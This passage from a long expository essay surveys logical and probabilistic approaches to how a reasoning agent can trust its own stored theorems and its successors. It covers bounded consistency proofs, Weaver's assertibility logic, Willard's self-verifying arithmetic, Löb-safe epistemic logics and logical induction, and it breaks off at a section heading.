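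However, "eventually" matters for a physical agent. If we ignore all constants, (log k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k passes about 3 × 10³², so the proof gives no guarantee about an agent limited to 10³⁰ symbols. The true threshold may be much lower, since 16 is only the degree that has been proved.

Duclaux and colleagues also show that a search for a proof can fail without there being an equally short proof that it failed. In a simplified version of their example, a program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will output 0. It outputs 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. In a sound system it cannot find one, because the proof's conclusion would be false. So the program outputs 0, but there is no proof of at most k symbols that it does. Likewise, an agent that has searched every proof up to some length and found no contradiction may be unable to prove this within the same limit.

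### Certifying a slightly stronger system

No consistent system can prove that a stronger one is consistent, but it can sometimes give short proofs that the stronger one has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) shows that PA has such proofs for a theory that proves more than PA does, and that their length is polynomial in the given limit.

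The stronger theory is PA plus an axiom called slow consistency, due to Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann. The axiom uses a function F that grows extremely fast. PA proves that F(x) has a value for each particular number x, but not for all x at once, and the same is true of the lengths of Goodstein sequences. Let PA_x be the part of PA whose induction axioms cover only formulas up to complexity x. Slow consistency is the statement that for every x, if F(x) has a value, then PA_x is consistent. PA does not prove slow consistency, and PA plus slow consistency still does not prove the stronger, ordinary statement that PA is consistent.

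Freund and Pakhomov's proof has two parts. First, a weak fragment of PA proves that for every x, if F(x) has a value, then PA plus slow consistency has no proof of a contradiction with at most x symbols. Second, for each particular n, PA has a proof that F(n) has a value, and the number of symbols in that proof is polynomial in n. Together these give the certificate for n. A parent that reasons in PA could in principle use such certificates to approve a child that reasons in a slightly stronger system, subject to the usual limit on what consistency guarantees.

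Pudlák conjectures that this stops when T proves that S is consistent, in which case the shortest proofs of Con_T(n) in S would grow faster than any polynomial in n. If he is right, an agent reasoning in PA would have no polynomial-length proofs of these statements even for the next theory in the sequence, PA plus "PA is consistent".

One consideration in favour of the conjecture is that short certificates can be chained. If R has polynomial-length certificates for S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. So if every system could certify its next rung in this way, every system could also certify every later rung. But being stronger does not by itself make a theory hard to certify. Pudlák reports a result by Pavel Hrubeš about any theory S with finitely many axioms and any consistent extension T of S. There is always a true sentence that T does not prove, but that can be added to S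 so that S still has polynomial-length certificates for the resulting theory.

A proof of the conjecture would also settle the P versus NP problem in computer science. A contradiction of at most n symbols is a short, easily checked refutation of Con_T(n). If NP were equal to coNP, every true statement of this kind would also have a short, easily checked confirmation, and some theory could use these confirmations as proofs. So the conjecture implies that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. *Polynomial Consistency Proofs* (Freund, 2018) described the main question as wide open.

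### Ultrafinitism

Ultrafinitists doubt that numbers such as 10¹⁰⁰⁰ exist in any useful sense, and some also doubt that PA is consistent. The mathematician Edward Nelson announced in 2011 that even a small part of arithmetic was inconsistent, but withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao found an error. Timothy Chow asked on a mailing list whether a finite consistency statement might convince someone with these doubts. He asked whether there is a proof shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols.

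Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied with Pudlák's lower bound. If the bound's constant is 1, any such proof in PA has at least about 10²⁹⁵ symbols, so nobody will ever read one. A stronger system has a short proof, but a reader who doubts PA has no reason to accept it.

Length isn't the only obstacle. Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that a system's proof of its own consistency cannot reassure someone who doubts the system. If T had a million-symbol proof of a contradiction, it would also have a slightly longer proof of Con_T(10³⁰). A certificate is useful to an agent that already accepts what T proves and wants to connect T's theorems with its own records.

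Chow also describes a "strict formalist", who can check any formal proof but regards the symbols as meaningless. For the strict formalist, the consistency of PA remains an open problem forever, because the sentence that is supposed to express it is just a string of symbols. An agent that took this view could check every line of a certificate and still learn nothing about what its own prover will do.

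Still, the ultrafinitist view that claims about proofs matter only when the proofs are short enough to handle suits a physical agent. Gajda's *Consistent Ultrafinitist Logic* formalizes this view. Every proof carries a bound on the number of steps its computation takes and another on the size of the result. The user picks a limit, such as the 10⁹³ steps that a computer the size of the Earth could have performed in the Earth's lifetime, and accepts only proofs whose bounds are below it. The logic can encode its own proofs, and a program can decide any statement with a fixed bound by trying every possibility. Gajda concludes that the assumptions of Gödel's theorems are too strong for logics of this kind.

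Deciding statements this way takes a lot of computation. By Gajda's count, the number of possible proofs with n steps grows roughly as 81ⁿ, so the Earth-sized computer could check all proofs of up to about 48 steps. Gajda proves the logic consistent by removing the bounds, which leaves ordinary intuitionistic logic (a logic without the rule that every statement is either true or false), already known to be consistent. This proof doesn't use the logic's encoding of itself. Dan Willard's systems, by contrast, do prove their own consistency, but they give up part of arithmetic to do so.

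Bounding every statement is also not enough to avoid the length-limited version of Gödel's theorem, because all four steps of that argument concern proofs of bounded length. If Gajda's logic can carry out those steps for its own encoded proofs, it is subject to the same kind of lower bound as T, and an agent that used it would also need longer certificates to cover longer proofs.

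## Third position: change the rule for action, or the logic itself

Ladders and certificates help the agent prove that opening valve 3 is safe. A simpler remedy is to require less than a proof of safety. On Saturday the agent has a record that φ is provable, and its designer could let it act on that record.

### Acting on layers of provability

Under the layered rule, the agent may open the valve if T proves φ, or □φ, or □□φ, and so on for any number of boxes. The list of stored theorems gives it □φ, so it may open the valve. It still can't derive φ, but it no longer needs to, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from acting.

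*Naturalistic trust among AIs* explains that the rule also works for lemmas. Suppose the list contains a lemma χ, and the agent has just proved χ → φ. By D1 and D2, T proves □χ → □φ. The list supplies □χ, so the agent gets □φ and may act. If the record shows only that another machine proved □χ, the same argument gives □□φ, which is also enough for the agent to act.

If T is sound, the layered rule is safe, because the agent only skips the search for a proof that exists. But consistency is not enough. PA* is consistent, yet it proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that every sentence is provable. An agent that followed the layered rule in PA* could take any action.

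Weaver shows that we can't go further and treat a sentence as equivalent to what remains after deleting its boxes, even for PA. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the box ("PA proves") from each clause gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that PA is inconsistent.

### When the number of layers is unknown

Suppose the agent finds a theorem prover that itself follows the layered rule, displaying a sentence once it has proved it with any number of boxes in front. When the prover displays χ, the agent can conclude that χ is provable at some number of layers, but the layered rule requires a particular number. If the prover also displayed the number, as the provers showing 1584 and 1585 do, the agent could use the lemma. The number would then fall at each step back towards the original proof.

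The designer could add "φ is provable at some number of layers" to the list of licences, and this would be safe if T is sound. But a prover that used the new licence could feed its results to another prover that also used it, and the agent would then need to know how many times this had happened. If the designer dropped the count, an action would pass if it is safe or if T proves that it passes, and by Löb's theorem every action passes under that rule.

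More boxes don't help with Weaver's quantified and disjunctive cases either, because in both, a sound T may fail to prove the sentence the agent needs, no matter how many boxes are put in front of it.

For quantified belief, the agent could instead prove instances one at a time when it needs them. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, studies "selector proofs". A selector is a program that turns any number x into a PA proof that x has a given property, and it comes with a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. Artemov gives a selector that proves, for each x, that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Given a derivation, the program finds the complexity of the derivation's formulas and applies a partial truth definition for that complexity, much as Pudlák's certificates do.

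Once the agent has run a selector on a particular number, it has a proof for that number and can use the result. Suppose it has a selector for "the controller responds correctly to sensor reading x". When reading 57 arrives, it can prove that the controller will respond correctly to 57. But if it must decide beforehand whether to install the controller, it needs the general statement that the controller responds correctly to every reading, which the selector doesn't provide.

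Artemov argues that his selector amounts to a proof in PA of PA's consistency, and that no logical barrier therefore prevents AI from verifying itself. He accepts that PA does not prove the usual consistency sentence, but denies that this sentence faithfully translates "PA is consistent". Even on his view, the formal definition of a selector proof is too broad, because a trivial program also meets it. If x codes a proof of 0 = 1, the program derives whatever it needs from the contradiction. Artemov excludes this program by requiring a genuine informal proof behind the formal one, but an agent that checks only formal conditions cannot apply that test.

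### Assertibility

Weaver's own proposal replaces formal provability with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational warrant for asserting it. In mathematics, that warrant is an informal proof, meaning an argument that compels anyone who follows it to accept the conclusion. Weaver (2011) argues in *The semantic conception of proof* that no fixed list of axioms captures this notion, because anyone who recognises that a list is sound can then prove its consistency, which the list itself does not prove.

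Write 𝔸φ for "φ is assertible". Weaver's system has six principles:

- 𝔸(φ and ψ) holds exactly when 𝔸φ and 𝔸ψ both hold.
- 𝔸(φ or ψ) holds exactly when 𝔸φ or 𝔸ψ holds.
- If 𝔸φ(n) holds for some n, then 𝔸(for some n, φ(n)).
- 𝔸(for every n, φ(n)) holds exactly when 𝔸φ(n) holds for every n.
- If 𝔸(φ → ψ) and 𝔸φ, then 𝔸ψ.
- Capture: φ → 𝔸φ.

The fourth principle is designed for quantified belief. Weaver justifies it by arguing that infinitely many proofs, one for each number, can be combined into a single proof if proofs are allowed to be infinitely long. A warrant in this sense may therefore be impossible for any physical agent to check.

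Capture would be wrong for provability in T, since many true sentences have no proof in T. Weaver defends it by reading "if φ, then ψ" constructively, as the claim that an argument for φ can be extended to an argument for ψ. Anyone who has a proof of φ can recognise it as a proof, and so can prove that φ is assertible. *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) develops a variant, relative to a given theory, that keeps the other principles, but in which capture does not hold for every sentence.

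The logic is intuitionistic, so "φ or not φ" is not a general law. Weaver adds it as an axiom for sentences of ordinary arithmetic, but not for sentences about assertibility. This is because two arguments may each depend on the other for their validity, and then whether either is valid may have no definite answer.

The system leaves out the principle called release, 𝔸φ → φ. Accepting this seemingly obvious principle means trusting every possible proof, including proofs that use release. *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) adds that mathematicians keep accepting new axioms without any outside guarantee that the growing collection will stay consistent.

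Adding release would in fact make the system inconsistent. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible. But by capture, L is assertible. This is a contradiction, so not L.
2. With release, if L were assertible, L would hold. Since L does not hold, L is not assertible.
3. That is what L states, so L holds, which contradicts step 1.

Without release, the argument stops after step 1, but the result is still odd. By capture, "not L" is assertible. If L were also assertible, a contradiction would be too. So if no contradiction is assertible, L is not assertible, which means that L holds. But step 1 refuted L, so the system refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

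In classical logic, the two negations would cancel and 0 = 1 would be assertible, but they do not cancel in intuitionistic logic. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, derives the same result in a later system and takes it to mean that one cannot rule out a compelling argument for 0 = 1. The theorem is still troubling if an agent is about to open valves because it is assertible that doing so is safe.

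### A system that affirms its own theorems

Weaver adds the six principles to T and extends the axioms of logic and induction to sentences that contain 𝔸. One more axiom, the jump axiom, states that all the axioms so far are assertible. We call the resulting system W.

Capture already shows that each axiom is assertible, but only one at a time. The jump axiom covers infinitely many of them in a single sentence, which allows W to prove that all its theorems are assertible:

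1. Every axiom other than the jump axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible, by capture.
3. Whenever φ and φ → ψ are assertible, so is ψ, by the fifth principle. The fourth principle extends this to steps that contain "for every n".
4. So, by induction on the length of a proof, every theorem of W is assertible.

W comes closest to the soundness schema by proving, for all φ at once, "if φ is provable in W, then φ is assertible". Without release, it can't go on to infer φ. W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By the familiar four-step argument, each instance of "g does not code a proof of a contradiction in W" is provable in W, so each instance is assertible, and by the fourth principle the general statement is assertible too. By Gödel's theorem, W still can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

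Weaver also shows that if T is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, W does not prove φ, 𝔸φ, 𝔸𝔸φ, or φ with any larger number of 𝔸s in front. The proof builds a growing list of rejected sentences in stages. At stage 0, the list contains every false sentence of arithmetic but no sentence of the form 𝔸φ. At each later stage, 𝔸φ joins the list if φ was on it one stage earlier. An implication joins if, at that stage or an earlier one, its second half is on the list and its first half is not.

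A false sentence φ is on the list at stage 0, 𝔸φ is added at stage 1, 𝔸𝔸φ at stage 2, and so on. Release for 0 = 1 is on the list from the start, because 0 = 1 is on it and 𝔸(0 = 1) is not. Capture is never added, because φ is always listed before 𝔸φ. Weaver checks that no axiom of W is ever added and that logical steps from unlisted sentences never lead to a listed one, so no theorem of W is ever on the list.

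### What licenses the action

Under Weaver's rule for acting, the box rule, 𝔸φ licenses any action that φ licenses. The agent now reasons in W, and its list contains theorems of W. It derives 𝔸φ from the record that φ is provable and opens the valve.

The rule also handles the two cases where the layered rule failed. If every φ(n) is provable, then every φ(n) is assertible, and the fourth principle makes the general statement assertible too. If the agent has proved "φ or φ is provable", it can infer "φ or 𝔸φ", and capture turns this into 𝔸φ. Unlike deleting the boxes, the box rule does not let the agent act as if PA were inconsistent, because W cannot remove references to provability from inside an implication.

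An unknown number of layers is still a problem. Suppose another prover follows the box rule and displays any sentence it has proved with some number of 𝔸s in front. The agent again doesn't learn what that number is. W does not in general prove 𝔸𝔸φ → 𝔸φ, since for φ = "0 = 1" this implication is added to the list of rejected sentences at stage 1. Weaver's guarantee doesn't cover an unspecified number of 𝔸s either. The sentence "0 = 1 is assertible at some number of layers" is never added to the list, because at every stage there are sentences with longer strings of 𝔸s in front of "0 = 1" that have not yet been added.

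It is harder to say why assertibility should justify an action. Inside W, the agent can prove that opening the valve is assertibly safe but cannot conclude that it is safe. The reassurance comes from Weaver's theorem, which the designer proves outside W by assuming that T is sound. If T is PA*, W proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so the box rule permits every action.

The axioms of W also don't require 𝔸 to mean anything as strong as a perfect warrant. Weaver notes that any structure that satisfies T also satisfies W if we declare every sentence assertible. The designer's trust in T therefore justifies the box rule, just as it would justify the layered rule or a program that uses its list without reasoning about why it should. Weaver adds a single rule that also handles the quantified and disjunctive cases, with a proof that it is safe.

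A designer might prefer the agent to infer φ itself once it has proved 𝔸φ. Release is consistent in several of Weaver's systems when it is used as a rule for finished proofs rather than as an implication. He left the rule out of W because a theorem whose proof uses it k times is then provably assertible only with k + 1 𝔸s. He suggests accepting proofs that use the rule once, then proofs that use it twice, and so on. This brings back something like the ladder, because a single use of the rule already lets the agent infer the consistency of W, which W cannot prove, from "the consistency of W is assertible".

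### Handing over control

The box rule deals with one action at a time. But to build a successor that will act independently, the parent must approve all of the successor's actions in advance. Weaver's easy solution is to have the successor only prove theorems, while the parent takes every action.

For successors that do act, he adds an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each one larger than the next. The first agent may act if it proves the goal with κ₁ 𝔸s in front, the second needs κ₂, and so on. The parent knows that whatever its child proves is assertible. This adds one 𝔸 to the child's κ₂, which gives κ₁, so the parent may activate the child. All the agents reason in the same system.

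No ordinary whole numbers could satisfy all these axioms, since they would have to decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, because any single proof mentions only finitely many of the constants. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large unspecified number and admits that the solution is nonstandard. The solution also seems open to the procrastination paradox. The parent must prove that its child will take some action, but activating a further successor counts as an action, so the criteria allow every agent to leave the goal to the next.

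### Arithmetic that proves its own consistency

Weaver's system leaves arithmetic unchanged and adds a new notion. Dan Willard, a computer scientist, instead weakened arithmetic until a system could safely contain an axiom stating that the system itself is consistent. The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write, as with the system U, but adding it to a system as strong as PA produces a contradiction.

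*Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard, 2001) uses a language with functions such as subtraction, division and logarithm, whose results are never larger than their largest input. The language can still express x + y = z, by stating that z is at least x and z − x = y. Willard's systems also contain every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes this test", translated into this language. But they do not guarantee that results exist. For example, they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product.

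How much has to go depends on which proofs the consistency statement covers. Willard has two main systems:

- IS can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. It proves that it has no semantic tableau proof of 0 = 1. A tableau proof of φ starts from "not φ" and breaks it into simpler pieces until every branch contains a contradiction. It never combines φ with φ → ψ to get ψ.
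- ISREF cannot even prove that every number has a next number. In exchange, it proves that it has no ordinary proof of 0 = 1, including proofs that do combine φ with φ → ψ.

Systems of this kind can hardly be improved. Willard cites a theorem of Robert Solovay, extending work by Pavel Pudlák, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it also proves that every number has a next number.

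Löb's argument fails in these systems because they can't establish the derivability conditions. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, notes that the conditions need not hold in weak theories. PA proves D2, for example, by joining two proofs. The code of the joined proof is a larger number, and ISREF can't prove that a larger number always exists. In IS, one would have to convert the joined proof into a tableau, which can be enormously longer.

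Willard proves that ISREF is consistent by imagining that the numbers stop at some number i. The basic axioms stay true on this shortened number line, because their functions never produce a number above i. The remaining axioms, called reflection axioms, state roughly that anything provable holds on any number line long enough to contain the numbers in the proof and short enough to leave out the last number. Suppose the system proved something false on such a line, and take the shortest line where this happens. The proof must use an axiom that is false there, which can only be a reflection axiom. But a reflection axiom is false only if the system proves something false on a still shorter line, which contradicts the choice of the shortest line.

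Willard's axioms look contrived because they refer to themselves. Pakhomov found a more natural example, a weak theory of sets with no such axiom. It states that each particular finite number exists but does not prove that every number has a next one. Any single proof uses only finitely many axioms, which are all true in some finite world. The theory can use this argument to prove that none of its proofs ends in a contradiction.

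### Whether this is enough to reason about programs

Consistency alone would not let the agent use its list, but ISREF also proves a weakened soundness schema. Under this schema, if φ has a proof, then φ holds for all numbers up to x, provided that x is not too close to the end of the number line. Willard proves a version of Löb's theorem that rules out the full schema for statements about every number, even in systems that do not prove that every number has a next one.

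This suits a physical agent well. Suppose φ is "there is no accident at any time step", and the agent has a record that ISREF proves φ. Because ISREF has a name for each number, the agent can prove that 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is not at the end of the number line. So it can conclude that there will be no accident in the first 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The agent trusts the same system that it reasons in, and it doesn't need a ladder, a certificate or a proof length to do so.

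The drawback is that the agent can know very little about unlimited processes. If its description of the plant implies that every time step has a next one, Solovay's theorem applies and the system can no longer consistently prove its own consistency. In IS, the agent can't prove that every pair of files can be joined into one, because the number that codes the joined file is roughly the product of the numbers that code the two originals. It also usually can't prove that a program stops on every input, unless the theorem includes an explicit limit on the running time.

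Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, argues that computers can manage with such limits. For any fixed size, a system like IS proves that all numbers up to that size have products. The controller in the chemical plant has fixed memory and receives readings of 100 binary digits, so the claim that it responds correctly to every reading within a million steps covers finitely many cases. If PA proves this claim, so do Willard's systems. The agent has to find the limits and include them in what it proves. That is reasonable to ask for a valve controller, but much harder for a successor whose future programs nobody has written yet.

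An agent that takes φ from the list in memory and combines it with φ → ψ to infer ψ is using a step that tableau proofs leave out, so the consistency that IS proves doesn't cover that agent. Willard's 2018 paper partly fixes this by adding "φ or not φ" as an axiom, which lets a tableau use φ as a lemma with little extra length. A system like IS can still prove its own consistency with this axiom if φ concerns only numbers below a stated limit, but the incompleteness theorem applies again when φ is sufficiently complex.

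### Logics of knowledge and belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes a different part of the logic. It uses a kind of logic that philosophers and game theorists use to describe ideal agents, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ and Bφ means that it believes φ. In the usual versions, anything an agent knows is true (Kφ → φ), and its beliefs are consistent. The agent also has positive introspection, which means that if it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ (Kφ → KKφ), and negative introspection, which means that if it doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't. Belief has matching introspection principles.

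Positive introspection has the same form as D3. The counterparts of D1 and D2 are also standard in these logics, so Löb's theorem applies to any agent that can form self-referring sentences. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom, the agent knows every sentence, including false ones.

The Löb-safe logics drop introspection for both knowledge and belief and keep the rest. They also require the agent to believe whatever it knows, and they limit what it can believe. In the stronger logic, the agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. In the weaker one, it believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

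An agent with such a logic can know φ without being able to conclude that it knows φ. But it can use its memory. If it knows on Saturday that it knew φ on Friday, and Friday's knowledge counts as the same knowledge as Saturday's, it can infer φ using Kφ → φ.

The agent in the chemical plant probably could not adopt this logic. Its knowledge consists of what its prover has proved, and it can read the prover's code. Positive introspection is therefore D3, a theorem of T about that code, so the agent cannot drop it by choosing different axioms for K. The Löb-safe logics suit an agent whose knowledge is something other than formal proof.

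Even then, self-reference causes trouble. Weaver's argument against release requires only the principle itself, the rule that one may add 𝔸 to anything already proved, and a self-referring sentence. The Löb-safe logics have all three for K. The self-referring sentence in this case is M, which is equivalent to "the agent does not know M".

1. If the agent knew M, M would be true, so the agent would not know M. Hence the agent does not know M.
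2. That is what M states, so the logic proves M.
3. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows M, which contradicts step 1.

The argument uses no introspection, so dropping introspection doesn't block it. The logics are consistent only if sentences like M are unavailable, yet *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* says that a realistic agent can form self-referring sentences. The argument doesn't apply to B, because beliefs need not be true. But for the same reason, an agent that finds a belief in its memory can't use B to conclude that the belief is correct.

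## Fourth position: trust by degrees of probability

A belief that might be wrong can still justify an action. The agent in the chemical plant already accepts some risk that its hardware is faulty, so it could also accept a small risk that φ is false. Suppose opening valve 3 gains 1 unit of value and an accident loses 10,000. An agent that maximises expected utility then opens the valve if its probability for φ is above 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

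A programmer could make the agent assign a probability of 0.99999 to every sentence on its list. This works as well as letting the agent use the list as premises, but it has the same gap, because the agent has no reason to think the number is right when it reads its own code. To justify the number, the agent must reason about its own probabilities, and sentences about those can be as paradoxical as sentences about its own proofs.

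### A system that knows its own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a system to describe its own probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

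Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences that contain the symbol P. The probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the usual laws of probability and give every theorem of T probability 1. The system cannot also be certain of every true statement about where its probabilities lie, though that would be ideal. To see why, let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3", so that G is true exactly when the system assigns it a probability below 30 per cent.

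- If P(G) is below 0.3, the system is certain of this, so it is certain of G, and P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the system is certain of this too, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0.

Both cases are contradictory. Christiano and his co-authors therefore ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle is that for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

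Because the inequalities are strict, the system knows each of its probabilities to within any positive margin but need not know the exact value. P(G) still can't be below or above 0.3, for the same reasons as before. But it can be exactly 0.3, because no open interval ending at 0.3 contains 0.3. The system is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, but it assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3 and 0.7 to P(G) being 0.3 or more.

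Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and this system is an example. It assigns probability 0 to the contradiction ⊥, so by the reflection principle it is certain that P(⊥) is below 0.99. It is therefore also certain of the conditional "if P(⊥) is at least 0.99, then ⊥", because the first half is false. This is the probabilistic counterpart of a system proving its own consistency. If Löb's theorem carried over, the system would also have to be certain of ⊥.

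Löb's proof breaks down because the derivability conditions fail. D2 lets T combine a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ to get a proof of ψ. If φ → ψ and φ each have probability 0.99, the laws of probability guarantee only 0.98 for ψ. Requiring probability 1 avoids this loss, but then D1 fails. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the system would be certain of this and so of H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) is 1, but then the system is also certain that P(H) is below 1, whereas D1 would require it to be certain that P(H) is 1.

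That last result is a defect, since the system is certain of a falsehood about itself. It is also wrong about G, though less seriously. P(G) is exactly 0.3, which makes G false, but the system still gives G a probability of 0.3. A more practical defect is that nobody can run the system. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them.

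The system also doesn't help with memory. It assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T, whether or not anyone has found a proof, so a list of stored theorems would add nothing. A real agent needs probabilities for sentences that it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. On each day n, it gives every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), which the paper treats as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a theorem prover for T adds the sentences it proves to a list.

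A trader is a program that sets a strategy for buying and selling shares on each day n. It must run in time polynomial in n, and its trades must vary continuously with the prices. On any day, we can value the trader's holdings under each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the prover's list so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

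For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day. Once the prover has listed the sentence, every share is worth $1, so the trader's total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

The algorithm sets its prices by simulating the traders. On day n, it combines more of them than the day before into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down its list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day. Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices. The combined trader therefore gains at most $1 in total.

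Like the list in the chemical plant, the prover's list contains sentences without their proofs. The betting criterion treats these sentences as settled by excluding any truth assignment that makes one of them false. A logical inductor therefore relies on its stored theorems by a built-in rule and does not have to justify them.

The inductor also learns to assign high probability to theorems before the prover reaches them. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1, however long the proofs are. This helps with Weaver's example of a proof too long for anyone to write. Similarly, for any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to T having no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols tends to 1.

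Löb's theorem still limits what a logical inductor can become certain of. In the limit, it gives probability 1 only to sentences that T proves, so every instance of the soundness schema that T cannot prove ends up with a probability below 1. The probability it assigns to T being consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim that this value is high.

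### Trust in one's later beliefs

The self-trust theorem is about the inductor's own future prices, which reflect all its reasoning and not just its proofs. Its statement needs some notation:

- f is a function that picks a later day, so f(n) > n, and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).
- φₙ is a sentence, pₙ a rational probability and δₙ a positive rational number, and programs can compute all three sequences in time polynomial in n.
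- Sₙ is a soft test of whether the later probability of φₙ is above pₙ. It is 0 if that probability is at most pₙ, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n.

The theorem, in the version that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give, states that

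lim inf (Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Sₙ] − pₙ · Eₙ[Sₙ]) ≥ 0 as n → ∞.

This means that for any positive margin, the difference in brackets eventually stays above minus that margin. If Eₙ[Sₙ] is not close to 0, we can divide by it to find that the inductor now considers φ at least about 95% likely, given that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely.

The test must be soft because the theorem would be false with a sharp one. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), the probability of φₙ is below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false. The inductor can work this out today, so it should not defer to its later self about φₙ. With the soft test, the inductor doesn't learn the exact later probability, so it can't tell which side of 0.5 that probability falls on.

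A logical inductor handles the sentence "you assign me less than 30 per cent today" much as the 2013 system does, and its price for the sentence tends to 0.3 as the days pass. But anyone can compute each day's price afterwards, so each day's sentence turns out to be either true or false. The price ends up so close to 0.3 that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether the sentence is true.

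None of this removes the procrastination paradox, which does not depend on formal proof.

### A belief whose grounds are gone

Since f(n) is always greater than n, the theorem lets Friday's agent trust Saturday's, but it doesn't let Saturday's agent trust Friday's. This is reasonable, because Saturday's agent may know more. If Friday's agent gave a conjecture probability 0.98 and the prover refuted it overnight, Saturday's agent should not defer to Friday's estimate.

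A related theorem shows that, for large n, the inductor's probability for φₙ is close to the probability it expects to have later. So if Friday's agent gives φ probability 0.999, it expects Saturday's probability to average about 0.999 too, and it can give a chance of at most about 0.002 to Saturday's probability being below 0.5. But this is a prediction made on Friday, and it does not give Saturday's agent a reason to believe φ.

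Saturday's agent can get such a reason from its track record. A trader's strategy can use all earlier prices. Suppose the inductor keeps pricing certain sentences at 95 cents, later lets them fall to 80 cents for no good reason, and the prover then lists nearly all of them. A trader that buys at 80 cents will profit, and a logical inductor can't be exploited this way forever. It therefore learns to rely on its old confidence to the extent that this confidence has proved justified. This argument holds even if the original grounds are lost, because the inductor stores only prices, not the reasons for them.

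I think this is the probabilistic approach's best answer to the problem of memory. It treats an old belief like the word of any other source, as evidence whose value depends on how such beliefs have turned out. It therefore also goes some way towards naturalistic trust.

### What the guarantee is worth on a particular Saturday

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, but the agent has to decide about the valve on one particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its probabilities on day 23 are set to zero. So if Saturday is day 23, the betting criterion alone guarantees nothing about the valve.

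No program can compute, in general, how long to wait before the probabilities become reliable. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's probability stays within that margin of 1 if T proves it. We could then decide whether T proves a given sentence φ by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether φ's probability is outside the margin after the computed day. If φ is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it is not, its probability converges to something below 1, so we eventually find a violation. But no program can decide provability in T.

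The specific algorithm does have a bound on how often it goes wrong. Its combination of traders gains at most $1 in total, and the losses within the combination come to at most $2, so trader number k, if it takes no risk, can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. One such trader buys a share of the theorem the agent is about to use whenever the prover has already listed that theorem and the share costs less than 90 cents. Each purchase gains at least 10 cents, so the algorithm can make at most 30 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ such mistakes from day k on.

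If k is 100, the bound allows about 7.6 × 10³¹ mistakes. An agent that had used one theorem per second since the Big Bang would have used about 4 × 10¹⁷, and the bound would allow it to be wrong every time. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical and intend it as a theoretical model. A designer could still test a practical approximation and measure how often its confident beliefs are right, but the evidence would come from the tests, not the theorem.

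### Heuristic arguments

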